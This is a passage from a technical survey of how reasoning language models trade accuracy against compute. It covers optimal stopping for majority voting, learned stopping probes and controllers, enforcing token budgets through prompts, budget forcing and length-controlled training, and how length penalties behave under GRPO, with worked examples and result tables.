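Majority voting allows an exact calculation. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The system knows this probability but not which answer is right. It draws one sample at a time at a price of 0.01. When one answer leads by d votes, the probability that it is right is

0.6^d / (0.6^d + 0.4^d).

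Only the lead matters, so 4–0 and 10–6 are equally strong evidence. The best rule is therefore to stop at a certain lead.

| Lead at which the system stops | Accuracy | Average samples | Accuracy minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 1.0 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 3.8 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 77.1% | 8.1 | 0.690 |
| 4 | 83.5% | 13.4 | 0.701 |
| 5 | 88.4% | 19.2 | 0.692 |

The system should stop when one answer leads by four votes. If it had to choose the number of samples in advance, the best number under this penalty would be eleven, with an accuracy of 75.3% and a net value of 0.643. A fixed vote would need 23 samples to match the accuracy that early stopping reaches with an average of 13.4.

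The one-step rule fails here. A second sample alone never improves a vote, so the rule stops after the first sample, at 60%. At a lead of three, another answer would need at least four more samples to take the lead, yet continuing is still worth the extra compute.

Hay and colleagues show that the average number of further steps under the best stopping rule is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per step. Before any sample, the system has a 50% chance of guessing right, so perfect information is worth 0.5. With a penalty of 0.01 per sample, the average is therefore at most 50 samples. The number of samples in a single run has no upper limit, because the votes can stay close indefinitely.

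Applying the same penalty per sample to every question also means stopping at different levels of confidence. If each sample is right with probability 0.8, the best lead under the same penalty is three, which gives an accuracy of 98.5%. The system should therefore accept a 16.5% chance of error on the harder question but only 1.5% on the easier one, where it needs fewer samples to become confident. A threshold of 83% for both would stop the easier question at a lead of two, even though the accuracy gained by continuing to three would outweigh the penalty for the extra samples.

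### Agreement and entropy

A deployed system can't measure how often its samples are right, so practical stopping rules use signals it can observe. Adaptive Self-Consistency (ASC) draws one sample at a time and stops when the estimated probability that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often reaches a threshold, typically 95%. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC) draws samples in batches, typically of five, and stops when all the answers in a batch are the same.

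Other rules use entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. Wu and colleagues describe a method that ends a reasoning trace when entropy falls below a threshold.

Agreement and low entropy show only that the model is consistent, and its most common answer may be wrong. High entropy is also ambiguous, because the next reasoning steps may resolve the uncertainty or make no progress.

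ASC starts each question with no information about how the model's answers are usually distributed. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) estimate this distribution from earlier questions and update the estimate after each sample. An exact update must consider every way of matching the observed answers to the expected frequencies, which quickly becomes too slow. Their method keeps separate counts for only the two most frequent answers and combines the rest. They prove that, when the expected frequencies are known, this loses no efficiency in the limit of very high confidence.

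The number of samples the method needs depends largely on the gap in frequency between the two most common answers. If their frequencies are p₁ and p₂ and the allowed error is δ, the average number of samples grows in proportion to ln(1/δ) / [(p₁ − p₂) ln(p₁/p₂)]. A question whose top two answers have frequencies of 0.4 and 0.3 therefore needs nearly ten times as many samples as one with 0.5 and 0.2.

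Huang and colleagues tested the method on commonsense questions by redrawing from 40 recorded answers per question. With a 99% confidence target and frequencies learned from other questions, it used 22–32% fewer samples than ASC on three models. Accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.5 percentage points. The operator sets a limit on the error rate rather than a penalty on compute. An error here means failing to find the model's most common answer.

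### Probes that predict the gain

A single trace has no votes to count, so many systems use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state and estimates whether its current answer is right. Ehab and colleagues instead trained a small network to maximise accuracy minus λ times length. To collect training data, they interrupted each trace after every paragraph, made the model answer and graded the result. The table compares the two approaches on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using the best-scoring setting of each.

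| | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH-500) | Harder competition problems (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 88.7%, 1,219 tokens | 77.4%, 3,377 tokens | 48.0%, 9,873 tokens |
| Probe with a confidence threshold | 87.5%, 724 tokens | 76.9%, 2,247 tokens | 47.9%, 9,846 tokens |
| OS-Pruner | 88.0%, 496 tokens | 78.1%, 1,325 tokens | 47.1%, 9,190 tokens |

The paper's text reports 52.8% fewer tokens and a gain of 2.7 points on MATH-500, which does not match its table. The advantage is also less clear on a stronger model, gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, OS-Pruner cut that model's tokens by 35% but lost 2.9 points of accuracy, while the probe cut 6% and lost 0.3. In the experiments, the model had to give only a final answer after the interruption. Without that restriction, the DeepSeek model often resumed its reasoning in the answer.

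OS-Pruner needs a separately trained network for each price. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, avoid this by separating the forecast from the decision. Their method, BELT, trains one probe to estimate four probabilities:

- the current answer is right;
- the answer at the end of the full trace will be right;
- a right answer will be available at some later point;
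- the current answer matches the final one.

None of these four probabilities depends on λ. A small linear rule turns the probe's output into a decision for a given λ, and changing λ means refitting the rule or moving its threshold. Ni and colleagues examined a version that used the four probabilities directly and found that, when λ was high, it stopped where finishing the trace was unlikely to improve the current answer. It had learned to compare stopping with continuing, as the Bellman equation requires.

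On five sets of mathematics problems that differed from the training data, Ni and colleagues measured how many tokens each method could save while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B, BELT and OS-Pruner saved about the same amount, 46.0% and 45.2%. With OLMo-3-7B-Think, BELT saved 54.1% and OS-Pruner 49.9%, while DEER, a rule based on the model's confidence in its answer, saved 1.6%. BELT's clearest benefit is that it takes less GPU time to train. Its single probe for OLMo took about one fifty-fifth of the GPU time of five OS-Pruner networks.

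The system also has to predict how much compute continuing would take, because the remaining length of a trace is uncertain. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) has the model itself jointly predict the expected reward and the remaining length. The model's output scores for a set of reserved tokens encode this prediction at each token, with no extra pass through the model.

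### A learned sampling controller

*Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that decides when to stop sampling answers for a majority vote. The controller is a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor. Its state is seven numbers: the vote counts of the five most common answers, the number of samples so far and the entropy of those vote counts. The controller can stop and return the leading answer, or draw one, two or four more samples in parallel, up to 32 in total.

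Each new round of sampling subtracts λ_lat from the controller's reward, and each new sample subtracts λ_comp. At the end, the controller receives +1 if its answer matches the majority vote over all 32 samples and −1 otherwise, whether or not the answer is correct. Rewarding correct answers instead lowered average accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 54.6% to 53.7% and raised the number of samples from 10.9 to 17.0. Vote counts don't indicate whether the most common answer is correct, so rewarding correctness mostly adds noise.

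The main experiments set λ_comp to 0.0075 and λ_lat to zero. Since the rewards for success and failure differ by 2, a sample is worth drawing if it raises the chance of matching the full vote by more than 0.375 percentage points. The researchers trained a controller for each model on 200 mathematics questions and tested it on three competition sets, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The table gives averages over the three sets for two of the four models. The number of sequential tokens, which the model must generate one after another, approximates delay.

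| Model and method | Accuracy | Samples | Rounds | Total tokens (thousands) | Sequential tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fixed vote | 54.8% | 32.0 | 1.0 | 226.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ASC | 54.8% | 15.3 | 15.3 | 133.8 | 133.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ESC | 54.4% | 20.3 | 4.1 | 172.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, controller | 54.6% | 10.9 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 32.5 |
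| GPT-4.1-nano, fixed vote | 27.8% | 32.0 | 1.0 | 86.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, ASC | 27.8% | 21.7 | 21.7 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, ESC | 27.5% | 26.7 | 5.3 | 76.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, controller | 27.7% | 17.4 | 6.9 | 51.5 | 24.0 |

The controller used the fewest samples with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of its lead over ASC comes from ASC's cautious default threshold. When the researchers varied the settings of every method, the controller was only slightly more accurate than ASC for the same number of samples. A controller trained on answers from Qwen3-0.6B also remained competitive when it guided GPT-4.1-nano.

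The objective didn't penalize rounds, so a penalty can't explain why there were so few. Drawing one sample at a time therefore can't be worse than drawing four, since it gives the system more chances to stop. Yet the Qwen controllers drew nearly four samples per round, the largest batch available. They were probably not optimal for their own objective, and the shorter delay was a side effect.

The paper's Proposition 1 shows that maximizing the controller's expected reward is equivalent to solving the Lagrangian relaxation, not the budget problem. The proof is correct for any fixed pair of weights, because the expected reward and the Lagrangian differ only by constants. The main experiments set λ_lat to zero, which corresponds to a problem in which the limit on rounds never binds. In the proposition, "accuracy" means agreement with the 32-sample vote.

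A fixed penalty weight doesn't ensure that a controller meets a stated budget. The same λ_comp led to averages of 19.9, 13.0, 10.9 and 17.4 samples on the four models. An operator with a budget of 12 samples would have to train controllers with different weights until one met it.

### Separate prices for tokens and delay

A system with limits on both tokens and delay needs a multiplier for each, because the two can move in opposite directions. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) scores each way of answering a question as

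accuracy − λ_T × tokens − λ_L × seconds.

The stopping decision then includes how many samples to draw at once. In the two-answer example, suppose each round carries a penalty of 0.01 in addition to the 0.01 per sample. The rule that stops at a lead of four takes 13.4 rounds on average, so its net value falls from 0.701 to 0.567. The best rule of this kind now stops at a lead of two and has a net value of 0.615. Drawing eleven samples in a single round has a net value of 0.633, so the fixed vote is better than any rule that draws one at a time.

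The Qwen3-4B-Instruct results show the same conflict. Compared with the fixed vote, the controller saved 131,000 tokens per question but generated 19,000 more in sequence. If the small difference in accuracy doesn't matter, the fixed vote is the better choice whenever avoiding the delay of one sequential token is worth more than about seven times the price of a token.

The time a system spends reasoning depends on hardware as well as the number of tokens. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that sequential reasoning gained more accuracy per token than parallel sampling but took 1.6 times as long to reach comparable accuracy, because parallel samples make better use of a processor that is waiting for data from memory. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) notes that the same number of tokens can also take different amounts of time depending on how the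 server groups requests, whether it can reuse earlier computation and whether the stopping rule shares a processor with the model. A penalty per token that accounts for delay on a quiet server may therefore be too low on a busy one.

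## How is a fixed token budget enforced?

A fixed token budget caps the length of each reasoning trace, whereas a penalty on compute lets the length vary. An operator can enforce the cap by stating it in the prompt, having the software cut the reasoning off, or training the model to finish within it.

### Asking for a length in the prompt

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) under a stated number of tokens.

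| Requested limit | Qwen3-8B: average tokens used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: average tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B exceeded the tightest limit on 82.5% of problems and the loosest on 15.7%. Verma's conclusion that requesting fewer tokens did not reduce token use is too strong, because Qwen3-8B used 41% fewer tokens when asked for 256 than when asked for 1,024, and its accuracy was no worse. The request influences the length but does not limit it. Verma also counts using 735 tokens when asked for 1,024 as an error, although that is within the budget.

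In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured control as the share of test runs that stayed within the token limit. Their model, s1-32B, is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. With a token limit in the prompt, control was 40%, or two runs out of five. They found that the model could not reliably count tokens, even after training to do so. Limiting the number of reasoning steps did little better, at 60%, because the model responded to a lower limit by writing fewer but longer steps. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also found that, on programming tasks, models do not reliably keep to a token budget in the prompt.

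### Cutting the trace off or forcing an answer

A hard cap on generation always holds because the software stops the model at that length, whether or not it has answered. In Verma's tests of Qwen3-8B without a reasoning trace, a cap of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of responses, and accuracy was 51.6%. A cap of 512 tokens cut off 3.0%, and accuracy was 92.0%. With reasoning on and a total cap of 256 tokens, the model never reached its answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

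Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, which stops a model's reasoning at a token limit. At the limit, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then gives its best answer so far. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one way to do this, using a counter that tracks the reasoning tokens. When the count reaches the budget B, the software sets the score of every token except the end marker to minus infinity, so the model can only produce the end marker.

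This cap covers only the reasoning, so the answer needs a separate allowance. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* set a total limit of 32,000 output tokens, forced the reasoning to end at points between 0 and 28,000 tokens, and left the rest for the answer. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then began to level off. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B did better when their reasoning was cut off at a well-chosen point than when they reasoned freely, probably because some free traces used all 32,000 tokens before reaching the answer.

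Budget forcing can also set a minimum. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and appends "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. This raised the accuracy of s1-32B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The gains leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often can cause repetitive loops.

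When used as an upper limit, budget forcing has 100% control by construction, but it can interrupt useful work. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace with a 2,000-token limit in which the model spent 453 tokens understanding the problem and ran out before finding its mistake. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six recent models dropped substantially as a hard budget tightened from 32,000 to 1,000 tokens. Without a limit, the models averaged between 4,844 tokens (Gemini-3-Flash) and 18,099 (Qwen-3.6-Plus), and those that used fewer tokens tended to lose less accuracy under a cap.

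Another way to enforce a cap is to sample until a trace fits. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 655 tries on average to get a trace under 3,500 tokens, so this method stays within the budget only if discarded traces aren't counted. Accuracy was higher at tighter limits, the reverse of the usual pattern. They suggest that the model tends to have been on the right track from the start in short traces, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. The correlation between short traces and correct answers therefore doesn't show that shortening a trace would improve it.

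### Training a model to follow a stated length

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to reason for a requested number of tokens, using a method they call length-controlled policy optimisation. Each training question ends with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The training algorithm is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others sampled for the same question.

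Write n for the requested length and m for the actual length. The exact-length reward is

r = 1[correct] − α|n − m|,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The maximum-length reward is

r = 1[correct] × clip(α(n − m) + δ, 0, 1),

where "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Here α is the penalty per token of length error, not the surveys' efficiency weight. Aggarwal and Welleck set α to 0.0003 in the exact form and δ to 0.5 in the maximum form.

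Suppose the request specifies 1,000 tokens and a correct response takes 1,500. The exact form gives 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85, and the maximum form gives 0.5 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.35. The table extends the example to other lengths.

| Length of a correct response | Exact-length reward | Maximum-length reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

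The exact form penalises a response that finishes 500 tokens early as much as one that runs 500 over, so the requested length is a target rather than an upper limit. In Lagrangian terms, the multiplier on token use is 0.3 per thousand tokens above the target and −0.3 below it, but the Lagrangian relaxation of a budget does not allow a negative multiplier.

The maximum form rewards finishing early, but it does not impose a strict cap either. Ten more tokens reduce the reward for a correct response by 0.003, whether they fall just below the limit or just above it. The limit changes how much a correct response earns. A correct response of 1,000 tokens earns 0.5 if the limit is 1,000 and 0.8 if the limit is 2,000, so extra reasoning that makes a correct answer more likely is worth more under the higher limit. If a question takes at least 1,500 tokens to solve and the limit is 1,000, a correct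 response of 1,500 tokens still earns 0.35, which is more than the zero earned by stopping on time without solving it.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the exact form for 700 steps, then on the maximum form for another 120. On mathematics, the exact-length model's responses averaged within about 3% of the requested length. Responses that were too long and too short offset each other in that average, but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced that error to 10%. On subjects outside the training data, the average length missed the request by 21% for general reasoning and 41% for general knowledge.

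At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both L1 models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than budget forcing, which often interrupted the reasoning. The exact-length model scored about one point below a comparable model trained with a 4,000-token context and no length control, and the maximum-length model matched that baseline. The maximum-length model often used as little as half the tokens of the exact-length one because it could stop early on easy problems.

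At least one developer has used this method in a released model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), training used the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens", with N drawn from five values between 1,024 and 16,384. The model trained on the exact-length penalty for about 300 steps to learn to control its reasoning length, then on the maximum-length penalty for about 100 steps to shorten its reasoning where possible. In SABER, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues instead assign each training question to a budget tier based on how many tokens the original model used on it. They then use a system prompt and a length-based reward to train the model to stay within that tier's budget.

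### Training under progressively tighter caps

ThinkPrune applies a hard cap during training. It cuts each response off at L tokens and gives a reward of 1 if the remaining text contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct response gets the same reward at any length up to L, with no per-token penalty. The prompt also states the limit.

If L starts too low, the model rarely finishes and its accuracy can drop sharply. Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the cap in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The table compares this schedule with training at 2,000 from the start, using results averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

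| Model | Before training | Direct cap of 2,000 | Caps of 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

Tightening the cap gradually helped the two small models but not QwQ-32B. The first model had not been trained with reinforcement learning before, so some of its gain may come from the training itself rather than the cap. The other two models, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, lost two to four points.

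All the trained models still exceeded 2,000 tokens on average, because the tests allowed up to 32,768. On AIME problems, the first model averaged 5,631 tokens after the final round. GRPO probably explains much of this, because it trains the model by comparing responses to the same question. If every response to a hard question reaches the cap, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training then shortens reasoning mainly on questions the model can solve within the cap. An operator who needs a guarantee must still enforce a limit when the model is in use.

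The reported lengths also depend on how Hou and colleagues chose a version of each model. They took the one with the shortest responses among those that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on two earlier AIME exams. This reverses the budget problem by minimising response length subject to a limit on lost accuracy.

*AdaReason* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tightens the constraint progressively, but it trains several adapters (small sets of added parameters) and merges them so that an operator can adjust the budget at run time.

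### Useful answers from partial traces

A model that trains only on complete traces gets little training in answering from an unfinished one. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this by training over randomly drawn budgets. The model does not receive the budget in advance, so it must be able to answer at any point.

In practice, they generate one trace of up to 8,000 tokens and cut copies of it at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. At each cut, the model writes four answers of at most 128 tokens, and their average score is the reward for that budget. The total reward weights each budget by its probability:

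R = P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + P₄r₄.

If the four budgets are equally likely, a trace that supports the right answer from 3,000 tokens onwards scores 0.75 on average, because only the smallest budget cuts it off too early. A trace that supports the right answer only from 7,000 tokens onwards scores 0.25.

Training on random budgets therefore penalises delay without an explicit length penalty. If the budget could take any value from 0 to 8,000 tokens with equal probability, a trace that became right at T tokens and stayed right would have an average reward of 1 − T/8,000, which is a penalty of 0.125 per thousand tokens. Unlike λ, this penalty applies only to tokens generated before the model has the right answer, and a trace that never reaches the right answer is not penalised for its length.

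The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The last column averages over 32 budgets, one every 250 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average over 32 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO, full budget only | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| New method, full budget only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| New method, four budgets equally likely | 52.5% | 46.0% |

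Random budgets account for only 1.1 of the 3.0 points gained over GRPO in the last column. The other 1.9 come from changes that also help without random budgets: training the answer-writing step separately and using a less noisy estimate of how much each part of the trace contributed. Random budgets barely reduce accuracy at full length.

### Tags that set the effort

*AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets a model set its own level of effort. The model begins each response with the tag "[Easy]" or "[Hard]" and generates the rest conditioned on that tag. A user can override the choice by supplying the tag as the start of the response.

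The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 short solutions marked easy and 4,000 long ones marked hard. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward in three parts:

- 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one;
- 0.5 for the appropriate tag, 0 for the other tag and −0.5 for no tag;
- for responses tagged easy, up to 0.5 for being short compared with other responses to the same question.

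The right tag is "easy" if the share of correct responses to the question exceeds a threshold, so it depends on the model's current ability. The weights also remove the incentive to tag every question "easy", because on a hard question the right tag earns 0.5, while the wrong tag earns at most 0.5 through the length reward.

| Mode | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses | 21.3%, 16,890 tokens | 74.0%, 3,196 tokens | 91.0%, 349 tokens |
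| User sets easy | 14.6%, 1,652 tokens | 70.8%, 653 tokens | 90.8%, 314 tokens |
| User sets hard | 21.7%, 17,563 tokens | 71.2%, 5,960 tokens | 92.6%, 2,058 tokens |

The easy tag shortened responses on AIME by about 90% but lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. Responses with this tag still used five times as many tokens on AIME as on GSM8K, so the tag selects a way of reasoning but does not cap its length. When the model chose the tag itself, it marked over 99% of GSM8K problems and 76.2% of MATH-500 problems as easy. It solved more MATH-500 problems this way than with either tag fixed, but the lead over the hard tag was only 14 problems out of 500 and could be due to chance.

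### Token limits and effort levels from developers

Commercial controls on reasoning have moved from numerical limits towards named levels. In older Claude models, a setting called "budget_tokens" caps the number of tokens in each internal reasoning trace, according to *Extended thinking* in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, the setting is deprecated on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 reject it with an error.

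The replacement is the effort setting, which Anthropic recommends for controlling the depth of reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. The software writes the effort level into the prompt, so the model receives it the same way it would receive a written request for brevity. OpenAI's reasoning models also take a named effort level, according to the documentation of Docker, whose tools connect to several providers' models.

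| Control | What the user sets | Cap, price or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum new tokens | Total length of trace and answer | Cap on each response |
| Thinking budget in older Claude models | Length of the trace | Cap on each trace |
| Stated maximum in HyperCLOVA X THINK | A number of tokens in the prompt | Neither; the model has trained to follow the request |
| Effort in current Claude models | A named level | Neither |
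| Effort in OpenAI's reasoning models | A named level | Neither |

A higher effort level resembles a smaller penalty on each token, because both allow further reasoning for a smaller gain in accuracy. But a level such as "high" does not specify how much accuracy another thousand tokens must add. The same behaviour could also result from training with length targets, with penalties or with neither.

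A token limit can also be converted into a different setting before it reaches the model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens through a gateway, a service that passes requests to several providers. The gateway passes the limit directly to Anthropic's models but converts it to an effort level for OpenAI's. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens on average at all three limits, but a true cap might have given the same result, since the model never came near the lowest limit. The limit failed more clearly with DeepSeek-R1, which exceeded 1,024 tokens on 79% of calls, and Qwen3, which did so on 52%.

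Even a cap that works may have little effect if models use far fewer tokens than it allows. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a comparison of prompting methods on multiple-choice questions, models at the medium setting used only 7% to 20% of their reasoning budget. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

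## What does a fixed length penalty do in training?

A developer can put a price on reasoning during training by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. In the plainest version, a response of ℓ thousand tokens gets the reward

r = 1[correct] − λℓ.

With λ = 0.05, a right answer of 4,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.80 and a wrong answer of that length gets −0.20. The average of this reward over questions is A(π) − λC(π), so a training method that maximised it would solve the penalised problem. But most developers use a different reward, and the training algorithm GRPO rescales rewards in a way that often cancels λ.

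*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards from earlier work. The table includes the rewards from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model; DAPO, a variant of GRPO; and LC-R1, a method for training models to reason briefly. Here λ is the weight on each length term.

| Reward | Which responses it penalises | Penalty for one more token |
|---|---|---|
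| Plain | All | λ |
| Kimi k1.5 | Right answers, and wrong answers in the longer half of the range | λ divided by the gap between the longest and shortest responses to the question |
| LC-R1 | Right answers | λ divided by the length of the longest response to the question |
| DAPO | Responses near or over a length limit | Zero at first, then constant until the limit |
| Truncation | Right answers over a limit | Zero, except for a jump at the limit |

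Only the plain reward has the same price for every token on every question.

### Penalising only right answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer zero and a right answer

1 − α × s((ℓ − m)/d),

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to the same question. The function s is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here α is the weight of the penalty. It is always below 1, so even a very long right answer earns more than a wrong one.

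Dividing by d makes the penalty per token differ between questions. For a response of average length, one more token raises the penalty by α/(4d). With α = 0.1, a hundred extra tokens raise it by 0.025 on a question whose correct answers vary in length by about 100 tokens, but by only 0.0005 on one whose correct answers vary by about 5,000. The penalty per token is fifty times higher on the first question, which is probably the easier one.

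Exempting wrong answers from the length penalty also lowers the average penalty for reasoning on questions the model rarely solves. Suppose that, for questions A, B and C from the earlier example, a right answer receives a reward of 1 − 0.05ℓ and a wrong answer receives zero. If right and wrong answers are equally long, the average reward is accuracy times (1 − 0.05ℓ). For C, this is 0.048 at 1,000 tokens, 0.054 at 2,000, 0.064 at 4,000 and 0.060 at 8,000, so the best length is 4,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 under the plain reward. The best lengths for A and B remain 1,000 and 4,000. The three questions now use 9,000 tokens for a summed accuracy of 1.78, although another allocation reaches 1.79 with 7,000.

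Arora and Zanette trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics questions. They set α to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. On the training questions, higher values led to shorter responses and smaller accuracy gains. For the 7-billion-parameter model, α = 0.1 cut the average response on MATH-500 from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On AIME 2024, α = 0.2 cut the average response from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points.

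The savings were much larger on easy questions. Compared with training at α = 0, α = 0.2 saved 77% of the tokens on GSM8K and 22% on AIME. This comparison matters because reinforcement learning without a penalty also shortened responses on MATH-500 and AIME. At α = 0.4, length fell so quickly that the model probably could not adapt, and accuracy dropped more than at the other settings.

According to a proposition in the paper, the penalty preserves accuracy, assuming that every question has a right response and that the model can learn to give one every time. The best model then always gives the shortest right answer, so accuracy and length never conflict. The proposition does not cover a model that needs longer reasoning to be right more often.

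### A higher price on easier questions

The Adaptive Length Penalty, which Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Just Enough Thinking*, deliberately varies the price. The model answers each question K times, and p is the share of right answers. Each response then gets the reward

1[correct] − β × ℓ × max(p, 1/K).

Here the penalty per token is a fixed weight β times the solve rate, with a minimum of β/K for questions the model never solves. The penalty applies to wrong answers as well as correct ones.

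A single penalty rate gives little compute to questions the model has little chance of solving, but the Adaptive Length Penalty gives them a lot. With β = 0.05 per thousand tokens and K = 16, the penalty on question C starts at about 0.003 per thousand tokens, low enough to justify 8,000 tokens. The token counts for A and B don't change. The 7,000 extra tokens on C add 0.05 to accuracy, while 4,000 extra tokens on B would add 0.10. A lower penalty on hard questions can still make sense during training, because a question the model rarely solves now may become solvable later, and the model can only learn from right answers it finds.

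Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 100 steps and cut off all test responses at 4,096 tokens.

| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81%, 2,326 tokens | 80%, 646 tokens |
| OlympiadBench | 47%, 3,309 tokens | 51%, 2,107 tokens |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22%, 3,906 tokens | 24%, 2,254 tokens |

The original model's responses on AIME averaged close to the length cutoff, so many of them probably never reached an answer. Shorter reasoning can raise accuracy in such a test just because more responses finish before the cutoff.

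After training, the model used 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the questions. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. These ratios probably overstate how well the model judges difficulty, because Xiang and colleagues ranked the questions by each model's own solve rate. A response that hits the cutoff usually counts as wrong, so questions with long responses tend to rank as hard.

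Xiang and colleagues also counted phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning. After training, responses were about half as long and contained about half as many repetitions. Signs of backtracking fell by 62% and checking by 66%. Signs of planning fell by 55%, slightly more than length did, though they describe planning as relatively preserved.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty weight

In GRPO, the responses sampled for one question form a group, and the advantage of response i is

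(r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose four responses are all correct and are 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousand tokens long. Under the plain reward, their rewards are 1 − λ, 1 − 2λ, 1 − 3λ and 1 − 4λ. The mean is 1 − 2.5λ, so the differences from the mean are 1.5λ, 0.5λ, −0.5λ and −1.5λ. The standard deviation is 1.118λ. Dividing the differences by it removes λ and leaves advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty of 0.0001 per thousand tokens therefore gives the same advantages as a penalty of 0.1, apart from the effect of a small constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

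If all four answers are wrong, the rewards are −λ, −2λ, −3λ and −4λ. The advantages are the same as when all four are right, so training reinforces the shortest wrong answer as strongly as it would the shortest right one.

The weight does matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. This table gives the advantages for one such group at four values of λ per thousand tokens.

| Response | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
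|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.89 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.10 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.10 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
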